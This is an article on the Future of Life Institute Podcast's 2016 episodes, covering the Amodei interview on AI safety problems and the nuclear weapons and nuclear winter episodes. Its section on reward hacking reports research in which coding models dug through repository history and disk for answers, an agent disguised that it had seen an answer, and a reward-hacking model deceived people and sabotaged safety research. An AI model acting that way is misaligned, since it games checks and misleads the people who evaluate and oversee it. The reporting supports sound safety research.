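# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2016 under host Ariel Conn

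## How the podcast began and what it released in 2016

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a series of interviews about risks from powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that began work in 2014, produces it. In 2016 Ariel Conn hosted eight episodes, totaling a little over four hours. They cover artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, human brain emulation and, in one episode, earthquakes.

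The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is mainly concerned with existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In its newsletter for the end of 2016, FLI named AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology as the four areas it watched most closely. Two terms come up whenever the podcast's guests talk about AI. Narrow AI, such as the program from the company DeepMind that beat a professional player at the board game Go, can do only a specific kind of task. Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than humans in all fields. FLI explained in the same newsletter that it worried about a superintelligence's competence rather than malice, because a machine that is extremely good at reaching its goals is dangerous if people do not share those goals.

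The institute also funded research and campaigned, so it had its own positions on the subjects its podcast guests discussed. According to the *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), the institute started a grant programme for AI safety in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk, and by that autumn 37 researchers and institutions had received over $2 million. In 2016 it helped its home city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, pull a $1 billion pension fund out of companies that make nuclear weapons.

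In the episode of 30 December 2016, Conn introduces herself as FLI's Director of Media and Communications. Besides hosting the podcast, she wrote many of the articles on FLI's website, and several of the interviews began as companions to those articles.

### From two recordings to a monthly show

The oldest item in the feed is a twelve-minute *Climate interview with Seth Baum* (2015), which FLI released on 22 December 2015. Baum was executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research organisation with interests close to FLI's. The next item, dated 14 January 2016, is a conversation about nuclear weapons with David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Its title in the feed is still "nuclear_interview_David_Wright", which looks like the name of an audio file.

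Conn conducted both interviews, though neither feed entry names the interviewer. In *Were the Paris Climate Talks a Success?*, Conn (2015) writes that she talked with Baum on 18 December, six days after the talks closed. In *The Nuclear Weapons Threat and the Political Campaigns*, Conn (2016) writes that Wright "sat down with me". Each recording accompanied an article that summarised it.

The climate interview was about whether the Paris Agreement could work. Under the agreement, 195 countries would try to keep global warming below 2 degrees Celsius and aim for 1.5. Conn was doubtful. She found plenty of urging and advising in the text but no commitments, and she asked why the twenty-first yearly meeting should achieve more than the earlier ones had. Baum thought the agreement was "probably about as good as we're going to get." It set goals, let each country choose how to meet them and set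 no penalty for failure. He attributed much of this vagueness to the United States Senate, which was unlikely to produce the 67 votes needed to ratify a formal climate treaty. He also thought the exact target mattered little, because the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees is "pretty trivial" and any reduction in warming is worth having. He suspected that burning less fossil fuel would further destabilise the Middle East.

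The recordings then stopped for six months. *Content sequence*, the Future of Life Institute's archive of the podcast, lists nothing between 14 January and 25 July 2016. Conn kept writing during the gap, and the institute's *Author* page for her lists posts in March, April and June.

In the *FLI July, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), the institute told readers that it was "considering a leap into podcasting". Two interviews were already online, which suggests that nobody at FLI yet thought of them as a show. The institute offered a new recording, about earthquakes, as a trial and asked readers whether it was entertaining and educational enough to become a regular series. From then on FLI released at least one episode a month, usually in the last days of the month, and two in September. The running times below come from FLI's podcast feed.

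| Date (2016) | Episode | Speakers with Conn | Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Nuclear interview | David Wright | Nuclear policy and accidental war | 27 |
| 25 July | Earthquakes as Existential Risks? | Seth Baum, Martin Chapman | Whether an earthquake could set off a global disaster | 27 |
| 30 August | Concrete Problems in AI Safety | Dario Amodei, Seth Baum | Short-term and long-term risks of AI | 43 |
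| 20 September | Nuclear Risk in the 21st Century | Lucas Perry | Deterrence, missile alert, what individuals can do | 15 |
| 28 September | Robin Hanson on the Age of Em | Robin Hanson | A future economy of emulated brains | 24 |
| 31 October | Nuclear Winter | Alan Robock, Brian Toon | The effect of nuclear war on climate | 46 |
| 30 November | Autonomous Weapons | Heather Roff, Peter Asaro | Definition of such weapons and liability for them | 34 |
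| 30 December | A Year in Review | Seven FLI founders and staff | Developments of 2016 and hopes for 2017 | 32 |

Nuclear weapons took up three of the eight episodes and 88 of the 248 minutes. The podcast had few speakers. Perry worked for FLI, so two episodes had no outside guest, and Baum appeared in two of the others and in the climate interview.

### The earthquake episode

The trial episode is the least serious of the eight. Baum and Conn discussed a few extreme scenarios, and Chapman, a seismologist at Virginia Tech, contributed his knowledge of earthquakes. FLI said it modelled the format on the television programme *MythBusters*, whose presenters test popular beliefs by experiment, and *What If*, a series in which the cartoonist behind *xkcd* works out serious answers to absurd questions.

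*Could an Earthquake Destroy Humanity?*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) article that introduced the recording, acknowledges at the outset that an earthquake is a poor candidate for an existential risk, because earthquakes are local and rarely affect the whole world. To threaten everybody, an earthquake would have to set off something else that can spread. The article asks whether a single earthquake could worsen a biotechnological, nuclear or economic hazard enough to start a cascade that brings down modern society. In its July newsletter, FLI asked whether an earthquake could release a biohazard, launch a nuclear weapon or break the world economy, and called these questions "ridiculous".

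FLI's written material gives no verdict on the three scenarios. The institute later added a note to the episode's page, *Earthquakes As Existential Risks?* (2016), saying that the exercise "was just for fun" and that the speakers had wanted to see how far they could go. The note is a fair warning against citing the episode as research. GCRI, Baum's own organisation, described the question in milder terms in *Earthquakes As Global Catastrophic Risk*, which is only about a global catastrophe, an event that could kill a great many people and still leave humanity able to recover.

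Three months later, the show touched incidentally on another way an earthquake might lead to a worldwide disaster, through smoke from a burning city. In the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016), Toon mentioned the firestorm that followed the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. He guessed that it produced about 1 percent of the smoke to expect from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and thought the effect of one such fire would be too small to notice.

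Every later episode of 2016 was an interview or a conversation among staff instead of a scenario. Conn returned to the scenario idea in September with an article on what would happen if somebody took down the internet.

### How FLI published the interviews

At first listeners had to go to FLI's website or to SoundCloud, an audio-sharing site. The newsletters for July, August and September mention only SoundCloud. The *FLI October, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), which FLI posted in late November, includes the line "We're now on SoundCloud and iTunes!" The show had a spoken name, "FLI Audio Files", but Conn opens the October and November interviews without it, introducing herself as "Ariel Conn with the Future of Life Institute".

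For those two interviews, FLI offered a shortened text, a full transcript and the recording. It described the shortened nuclear winter text as "heavily edited" and the one in *Autonomous Weapons* (2016) as edited for brevity. The transcripts are therefore safer sources for quotations, though important numbers should be checked against the audio. In the nuclear winter transcript, Robock mentions 5,000,000 tons of smoke and Conn then asks about 5,000,000,000. Either she misspoke or the typist added three zeros. For the AI safety episode, FLI also supplied a glossary for newcomers to the field.

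The pages for the earthquake, nuclear winter and autonomous weapons episodes carry the same notice, in which FLI writes that it picks researchers and "thought leaders" who it believes will stimulate discussion, and that the interviews "do not necessarily represent FLI's opinions or views." The notice is reasonable, but it fits the outside guests better than the two episodes in which FLI's people talked to each other. It also leaves out how some guests came to be on the podcast. In the *FLI November, 2016 Newsletter* (2016), the institute presented the Roff and Asaro episode as part of a series of features on the AI safety researchers in its own grant programme. Listeners ought to know about this connection, though it does not make the guests' arguments wrong.

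### Missing subjects and the question of popularity

Biotechnology was one of FLI's four subjects, but no 2016 episode in the feed is mainly about it. FLI's archive and a second public listing of the feed show no missing episode on the subject. The closest was the earthquake episode, which included an imagined biohazard. None of the episodes from January to October 2017 is mainly about biotechnology either, although the September episode, on choosing a career, touches on it.

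FLI covered the field in writing instead. Conn wrote an article on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, in which she counted ten major developments in two months. In June she published another, "Writing the Human Genome", and in September Wakanene Kamau wrote for the site about new federal rules on biotechnology. The podcast covered climate change only slightly more than biotechnology. Between the Baum interview of December 2015 and an episode with Toon and Kevin Trenberth in April 2017, the only form of climate change it covered as a main subject was nuclear winter.

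The number of listeners is unknown. FLI's year-end newsletter lists five episodes under the heading "Our Most Popular Podcasts on SoundCloud and iTunes": the AI safety episode, nuclear winter, the Perry conversation, Hanson, and autonomous weapons. It gives no figures for plays, downloads or subscribers, and FLI does not explain how it chose the episodes. These five are all the episodes released from 30 August to 30 November. The list leaves out the Wright interview, the earthquake trial and the year-end episode, which had only just appeared and which the newsletter promoted separately. The list may reflect listening figures, but FLI could equally have listed everything it had released since the show became regular and called those episodes the most popular.

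### Later hosts and series

CSER's *FLI Podcast* (2019) shows that Conn was still presenting the monthly show in August 2019, when she discussed climate change with two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That autumn she also hosted *Not Cool*, a 27-episode series on the climate crisis, and brought Toon back for *Not Cool Ep 23* (2019). Lucas Perry, her guest in September 2016, also became a host, presenting 29 episodes of the *AI Alignment Podcast* between 2018 and 2020. The Future of Life Institute reprints listener reviews that praise him as the interviewer on the main show. Metacast's *Alan Robock on Nuclear Winter, Famine, and Geoengineering* (2022) shows that Gus Docker had taken over by October 2022, when he interviewed Robock, another guest from 2016. *Imagine A World*, an eight-part series about possible futures, followed in 2023. By mid-2026 the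 feed held 269 episodes, and Docker was presenting the show weekly. The twelve newest episodes the Institute listed at that time were all about AI, as was its 25 November 2026 episode, in which Connor Leahy discussed swarms of AI agents.

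## The episode on Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In the summer of 2016 Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI research, and they puzzled her. According to Conn's *Transcript* (2016), FLI's written version of the episode, researchers were adamant that the talks should cover only short-term issues. They did not want to worry about advanced AI, especially superintelligence. But when they described their own work, they kept bringing up control, transparency and bias, problems that advanced AI will also raise.

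Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied that overpopulation is already a problem, and that if people can solve it now, they will not have to worry about it later. She conceded that costs or other obstacles might make planning ahead harder than it sounds, and moved on. The concession is more important than she allowed, because Ng's comparison is about where to spend limited effort. Conn's reply works only if the same research helps both now and later.

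The Future of Life Institute made the same assumption on the page introducing the recording, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). It described long-term concerns as mostly the short-term ones with worse consequences. Its short-term examples included lost jobs, biased programs, decisions that nobody can trace, and Microsoft's trouble controlling its chatbot Tay after release.

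Conn then handed over to Seth Baum, who had attended one of the symposia. Baum was a guest, but he conducted nearly all of the interview, and Conn came back only at the end to thank the two men.

### How Amodei came to the subject

Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, that summer. He told Baum he had noticed how brittle accurate systems can be. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers does very well on similar speech and terribly on accents or background noise. Google's photo service used a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), which had labelled people of colour as gorillas and had no information that the label was offensive.

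More recently he had become interested in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding or penalising its actions. Engineers use it for robots and self-driving cars, and Google had just announced that it was using the technique to control power in its data centres. Mistakes in such systems have physical consequences. Baum asked whom the law should hold liable when software fails in a way its programmers never wanted, but neither man pursued the question.

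Amodei found that earlier research on these failures was scattered and much of it dealt with only one application. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers from outside machine learning who warned about AI smarter than humans. He found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted to start from systems that people were already building or would build within a few years.

He and five others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) about accidents, which they define as cases where a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They left deliberate misuse, privacy and fairness to other researchers.

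The transcript appears to place co-authors Paul Christiano at Stanford and Jacob Steinhardt at OpenAI, apparently because Amodei gave each institution before the name and the typist attached it to the wrong person. According to the paper, Christiano was at UC Berkeley, Steinhardt at Stanford and John Schulman at OpenAI, while Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The typist also ran Baum's question about reward hacking together with Amodei's reply, so the whole explanation appears under Baum's name.

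### Where things go wrong

Amodei sorted the five problems in the paper by where the failure begins. Every machine-learning system has an objective function, the measure it is trained to maximise or minimise. For a speech recogniser this might be the share of words it gets wrong, and for a Go program the share of games it wins. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, or may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Even with the right one, the system may do harm because it has not learned enough. The paper illustrates these failures with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

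A wrong objective function can produce negative side effects. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. A wrong objective function can also produce reward hacking, which means scoring well on the function in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Amodei compared this to a dishonest cleaner who shoves everything into a closet.

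Amodei and colleagues thought reward hacking had general causes beyond careless mistakes. One is that a cleaning robot sees the office only through its camera, so its reward depends on the images instead of on the office itself. Another is Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A robot that cleans more may use more bleach, but if the designer rewards the use of bleach, the robot may pour it down the drain.

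Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to do what people want when they can check only a little of its behaviour, because the right objective function takes too much effort to evaluate often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could ask about every object, but Amodei said that he might as well clean the house himself then. Baum thought that an AI system could learn the difference without much trouble. Amodei was also optimistic about the robot, but he meant it as a parable. Human preferences are full of details such as the fact that a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert but rubbish the day after. The paper suggests letting a system see its true reward in only a few of its attempts, perhaps 10 percent, and having it learn more easily measured signals that predict the reward, such as visible dirt.

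The problems that come from insufficient learning are safe exploration and distributional shift. A robot has to try things to improve, but it should not try, for example, putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Designers of robot helicopters can program an escape manoeuvre for when the machine gets too close to the ground. That works as long as they can foresee everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

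Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might bring harsh chemicals into an office. Amodei wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and become cautious, as Google's photo software should have done.

The episode describes this kind of harm less precisely than the paper does. Amodei told Baum that it happens while a system is "not fully trained", and compared the system to a child who has never touched a stove. The comparison fits the wet mop example but not the factory robot, whose training ends before the trouble starts. The paper's category is broader and includes any bad decision that results from too little training data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for its task.

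### Why designers cannot list every penalty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot gains 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct path takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, while a detour takes 7 steps and avoids it. The direct path scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour 10 − 7 = 3, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer subtracts 4 points for breaking the vase, the direct path scores 1 and the robot takes the detour. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect.

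The penalty for breaking the vase works because the designer thought of the vase. The robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and each kind of damage would need its own penalty. If the designer forgets one, the robot will do that damage even to save a single step.

Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version penalises the robot according to how far the room's present state is from its starting state. But this robot would also resist changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This requires a definition of "nothing", because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a good deal of harm. It is also hard to choose a measure of distance, since a spinning fan can count as a constant feature of the room or as a constant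 change to it. Amodei and colleagues present these ideas as preliminary.

### A disagreement about tactics

Amodei told Baum that humanity might eventually face Bostrom's scenarios and that he was glad somebody was thinking about them. He saw them as reward hacking, side effects and similar problems in a system more powerful than humans. His disagreement was "more tactical". He wanted to guess at a problem, test the guess on a real system, learn which part of it was right and try again. He hoped this work on present systems would help explain later ones.

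That is an answer to Conn's puzzle, and Amodei developed it the following year. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he wanted "a thread running from long term to short term things". His short-term example of distributional shift was the gorilla label, and his long-term example was a highly capable AI that learns in a simulation and then unintentionally does damage in the real world. He preferred this approach to talk of utility functions and incentives, which he thought hid many assumptions.

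jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarises a more specific worry of his. Most research had gone into making predictions and acting on them, on tasks with simple goals such as winning at Go. If those abilities ran far ahead of people's ability to specify complicated goals, people might have too little practice at specifying goals by the time AI reached human level.

Amodei admitted to Wiblin that some dangers probably arise only in powerful systems, and that he had much less confidence in anyone's ability to identify them in advance. His own work might also turn out to be ordinary machine learning with no bearing on safety. He accepted that risk because he thought that, in that case, nobody could have done useful safety work so early. That conclusion is too hasty, because even if experiments on weak systems failed to carry over to powerful ones, more theoretical work might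 still have been useful, and the experiments would have taken time away from it.

### The reception, and who would do the work

Amodei told Baum that the paper had been received better than he expected. The press presented it as serious engineers thinking about what could go wrong, without the usual Terminator robots. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and vocal critic of long-term worries, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and the paper gave them problems they could work on. People who worried about long-term risk also liked it, he said, despite its short-term focus. He had not met anyone who opposed work on such problems. All this is one author's account, given about two months after publication.

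Baum suspected that indifference was a bigger obstacle than opposition. When he was an engineer, his colleagues would listen to him talk about social impacts and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei did not mind if much of the field felt that way, as long as enough people worked on safety. A year earlier there had been too few, but now newcomers kept telling him they were interested. He expected that, as usual, interesting results would draw researchers in and overcrowding would send some of them elsewhere. Baum doubted this because, in his experience, researchers do not necessarily go where the need is greatest, and too many crowd into whatever is popular.

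Within a year, Amodei had moved somewhat closer to Baum's view. According to jefftk, Amodei said in 2017 that safety research tends to get too little investment because its benefits are more long-term than short-term, and that what gets explored depends heavily on researchers' interests. OpenAI then had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start.

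Amodei was right that newcomers would come. *AI in 2025*, a post based on the opening remarks at a workshop on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), describes an "explosion of interest" in the two and a half years since the first such workshop. More than 300 people attended the later one. But the rest of AI has grown quickly too, and Baum's doubt also looks sound, since governments were still trying to steer money towards safety research ten years later. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore held to drive investment in this research "so that it keeps pace" with capabilities.

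### Reward hacking in current models

Amodei had a real example of reward hacking by 2017. In a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets, his system found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race. Later examples are far more elaborate.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine AI models that write software, Claude Opus 4.8 and eight from Chinese developers. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes hidden tests. Gui gave each model 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects and ran every task three times. He blocked the network and removed later versions of the code from the projects' records so that the models could not find the answers, but nearly every model still looked for them. The models usually made an honest attempt first. When that stalled, they searched the project's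 history for the eventual fix, then the raw storage beneath the history, and then the rest of the disk. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks.

Gui attributes the habit to training in environments that leaked answers, the mechanism Amodei described to Baum. Gui's count may be somewhat high because his most severe class includes commands that list installed libraries, which a programmer might type for innocent reasons.

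Other evaluators have found the same behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a task and widened its margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

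Instructions do not reliably prevent reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model hacked its reward in 80 percent of runs. The rate was still 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 percent when the model was asked to use only the methods that the task's designer intended. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes a darker view of AI than Amodei does, but he reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. Two of the studies he reviews found that they mostly do, and another found the opposite.

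Training a model to have a good character has not solved the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this approach on a fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, which received character training and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could hack. The model still hacked when given tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack can pass.

### Whether the early work carried over

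The best evidence for Amodei's strategy comes from a method he, Christiano and others published in 2017. A person watches two short video clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and the system trains on the predictions, so the person has to judge only a small part of what the system does. This was a direct attempt at scalable oversight, and the researchers tried it on simple tasks such as video games.

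By 2022 Amodei was applying human feedback to large language models at Anthropic, an AI company that he and six others from OpenAI had founded at the beginning of 2021. He returned to the podcast that March as Anthropic's chief executive, with his sister Daniela, its president. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he still wanted to use current models "as a laboratory" for later problems. He also said that models with some of the worrying properties of future AI had appeared only in the last couple of years, and perhaps had not existed five years earlier. He was conceding that the systems of 2016 may have lacked those properties, though the human-feedback method remained in use.

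The method has limits. Rogero describes an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to hack its rewards also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. He also expects that checking code may increasingly delay software work more than writing it does, as AI agents produce code faster than the available tools can verify it. Scalable oversight is therefore still unsolved, and it matters more now than it did for the cleaning robot that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used as its example.

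Researchers now use another idea from the 2016 paper to measure the problem. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit, with an alarm that goes off if a system does. They also warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) contains 89 coding environments with planted weaknesses of this kind, so that researchers can detect hacks automatically.

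An accident at Anthropic closely resembled Amodei's 2017 example of an AI that moves from a simulation to the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

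The mistake in the set-up was human, which fits an objection to the whole list of problems. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the causes were often organisational. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found that managers could monitor the car's operators but rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Better exploration methods might have made the car safer, but they would not have made managers monitor the operators more often.

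In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic makes the broader claim that its own models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims or behaviour) that it has failed to notice. Three outside researchers from METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, since it rests only on Anthropic's internal report, and they did not have the fuller access that the company has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

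Ten years of experiments have made the problems in Amodei's paper much easier to find and measure, but current models still hack their rewards. The limitations Anthropic lists for its own case include that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Amodei's answer to Conn depends on drawing conclusions about future systems from current ones, and either possibility would weaken those conclusions.

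## The episodes on nuclear weapons

Conn's guests on nuclear weapons had to argue from false alarms, computer models and the few cities that burned in the Second World War. They could not study nuclear war by Amodei's method of guessing at a problem and then testing the guess on an existing system.

David Wright, the guest in January, was co-director of the Global Security Program at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In her article on the interview, Conn quotes him as saying that some people in the military now think a nuclear war is most likely to start with a mistaken launch. Wright wanted the United States to keep nuclear weapons only to deter or answer a nuclear attack, a policy known as "sole purpose". The Obama administration had not ruled out using them against chemical or biological weapons. Conn's article explains that this affects the size of the arsenal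 because each extra threat calls for its own specialised weapons. Wright told her that, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country could cut its arsenal from about 1,500 weapons to 1,000 and be just as safe. Instead, it was about to spend $1 trillion on improving its nuclear weapons.

### Hair-trigger alert and accidental war

In September, Conn returned to the danger of a mistaken launch with her colleague Lucas Perry in the Future of Life Institute's *What Is Our Current Nuclear Risk?* (2016). Perry began with deterrence, the idea that a country will not attack if it expects nuclear retaliation. Each side therefore wants to be sure it could still hit back after a first strike, but such a strike could destroy missiles in underground silos. Hair-trigger alert is meant to solve this by keeping the missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that a president can fire them before the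 incoming warheads land.

The drawback is that the president has to act on a warning alone. Perry estimated that it takes 5 to 15 minutes for radars to detect the missiles and officers to report them up the chain of command. That leaves the president about 12 minutes to decide, depending on where the missiles come from and how early the radars detect them. A president who launches on a false warning would start the war that the alert status was supposed to deter.

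Perry said the Union of Concerned Scientists had identified at least 21 occasions when a nuclear war almost began by mistake. He described two. In 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands in an exercise, and American early-warning sensors reacted. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a rocket off Norway that flew much like an American submarine missile. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Yeltsin had the case with the launch controls ready before his officers realised it was a scientific rocket. Alan Robock, a later guest, added when he returned in 2022 that Norway had told the Russians about the launch beforehand but the message got lost.

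As Perry tells it, the 1980 exercise only set off sensors, so "almost started" is too strong for at least one of his 21 cases. The Norwegian rocket supports his claim much better, because the false warning reached the one person who could order a launch.

Perry proposed taking the silo missiles off alert and relying on submarines and bombers, which could retaliate over hours or days. The argument is sound for submarines, which are hard to find at sea, but weaker for bombers, since Conn acknowledged in her January article that an attack might destroy the planes along with the silos.

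Conn also asked how many weapons the Defense Department thought deterrence required. Perry replied that studies put the number at 300 to 1,000, though he did not name them, and compared this with the 15,700 weapons in the world. That comparison is lopsided, because it sets one country's needs against the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed states. By Perry's count the United States had about 7,200, which is still 7 to 24 times what he considered enough.

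### Divestment

Conn guessed that the government would do nothing about any of this and asked what listeners could do. Perry recommended divestment, which means selling investments in companies that make nuclear weapons. Conn objected that governments pay for the weapons, so the money would not necessarily disappear.

Perry largely accepted this. He thought the main effect of divestment was stigma, because when many investors publicly pull out of a business, the subject gets attention and the business eventually becomes politically untenable. He cited campaigns against tobacco, apartheid in South Africa, child labour and fossil fuels. He also credited Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that traces investments in weapons makers, with persuading several European financial firms to exclude them. FLI had used the campaign's material to help Cambridge, Massachusetts, reach its $1 billion decision,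 and was building a web tool to let people check their own mutual funds.

Perry's examples do not establish much, because opponents of tobacco and apartheid also had taxes, lawsuits and sanctions, and he offered no way to tell how much divestment contributed. A weapons maker with a single government customer is also harder to shame than a cigarette company that sells to the public. The spending that Wright complained about has gone ahead. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the new American Sentinel missile should remain in service until around 2075, and essentially every nuclear-armed state is modernising or expanding its arsenal.

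### From burning cities to failed harvests

Robock, a meteorologist at Rutgers University, and Brian Toon, a physicist at the University of Colorado, discussed nuclear winter on the podcast in October. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Toon was one of five scientists who named the idea in 1983. The group had been studying how the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs filled the air with dust and smoke, and they applied the same reasoning to war. Toon told Conn that NASA, his employer at the time, stopped the group from presenting the work at a scientific meeting.

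Interest faded as the Cold War ended. In the early 2000s, when India and Pakistan were threatening each other over Kashmir, a reporter asked Toon how a nuclear war there would affect the rest of the world. Toon said probably not much, felt guilty about answering without checking, and spent a year or two of his free time working it out. He then took the problem to Robock, who had a climate model built for volcanic eruptions.

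They supposed that each country dropped 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on the other's cities. Toon's group took the area that burned in Hiroshima, applied it to modern cities and got about 6.5 million tons of smoke, which Robock rounded down to 5 million. After that the steps are as follows:

- The fires carry black soot into the upper troposphere, the top of the layer where weather happens.
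- Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it, and the air rises into the stratosphere.
- No rain falls in the stratosphere, so the soot stays for years and spreads around the world.
- Less sunlight reaches the ground. The surface cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls.
- Frosts come later in spring and earlier in autumn, and some crops do not have time to ripen.

The colour of the particles matters. Toon pointed out that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put two to four times as much material into the upper atmosphere, but that material was sulphuric acid, which is nearly transparent and mostly fell out within two years.

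Robock said average temperatures would fall by about 1.5°C, with larger drops in the middle of continents. Global food production would fall by 20 to 40 percent for five years and by 10 to 20 percent for the next five, he said. This would not be a nuclear winter in the strict sense, because summers would stay above freezing, but a war between the United States and Russia would cause one. Robock said such a war would produce 150 million tons of smoke, enough to keep the main grain regions below freezing for a couple of years.

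Even so, he did not expect extinction. He thought Carl Sagan, the astronomer who had helped to publicise the idea, had exaggerated the risk of extinction, since people in places like New Zealand could live on fish and sheep. Toon recalled estimates from the 1980s that a few hundred million people would survive by primitive farming. Such a war could still be an existential risk if civilisation never recovered, but neither man argued this.

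### Checking the numbers

The climate figures come from two 2007 papers. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, by Robock, Oman and colleagues, modelled the small war, and *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, by Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, modelled the large one. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee convened at the request of Congress compared both papers with later work.

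| | On the podcast | In the published work |
|---|---|---|
| Small war: cooling | 1.5°C (Robock), 1.25°C (Perry) | 1.25°C in 2007; 1.4°C, give or take 0.2, in later models |
| Small war: loss of rain and snow | 10 percent (Perry) | About 10 percent |
| Small war: soot remaining | A third after 7 years (Robock) | About 37 percent after 6 years in 2007; after 2 to 8 years in other models |
| Large war: smoke | 150 million tons (Robock), 510 million (Perry) | Cases of 50 million and 150 million tons |
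| Large war: cooling | 4°C (Perry) | 7 to 8°C for 150 million tons, about half that for 50 million |

Robock and Perry differ on the small war by less than the models do, so neither is wrong. But Perry's figure of 510 million tons is very probably a slip for 50 million, made by him or the typist. It is more than three times the larger published case, yet he paired it with only 4°C of cooling, which is what the paper gives for 50 million tons. Conn's question to Robock and Toon has a similar slip, with extra zeros.

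Later research has given less support to Robock's food figures. He generalised from models of particular crops in the United States, China and other large producers. In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, ran several crop models for the whole world with the same 5 million tons of soot. Over five years, production fell by about 3 percent for rice, 11 percent for wheat, 13 percent for maize and 17 percent for soybeans. These losses would be severe, but they are well below Robock's 20 to 40 percent.

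The estimated death toll had even weaker support. Conn had written in January that such a war could lead to a billion deaths, but Robock told her in October that the estimate of one to two billion came from a report that "sort of waved its hands" and was not a scientific paper.

### Whether a first strike would starve the attacker

Robock said that if the United States attacked Russia with nuclear weapons and Russia did not retaliate, the change in climate would still starve everybody in the United States. He and Toon call this "self-assured destruction", and he compared a country that threatens nuclear attack to a suicide bomber.

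The 2007 paper does not quite support this, because it spread the smoke over both countries. If Russia alone burned and produced half of the 150 million tons, the cooling would fall between the paper's two cases, somewhere between 4 and 8°C. The world was about 5°C colder at the depth of the last ice age, so famine in America would be very likely, but not every American would necessarily die.

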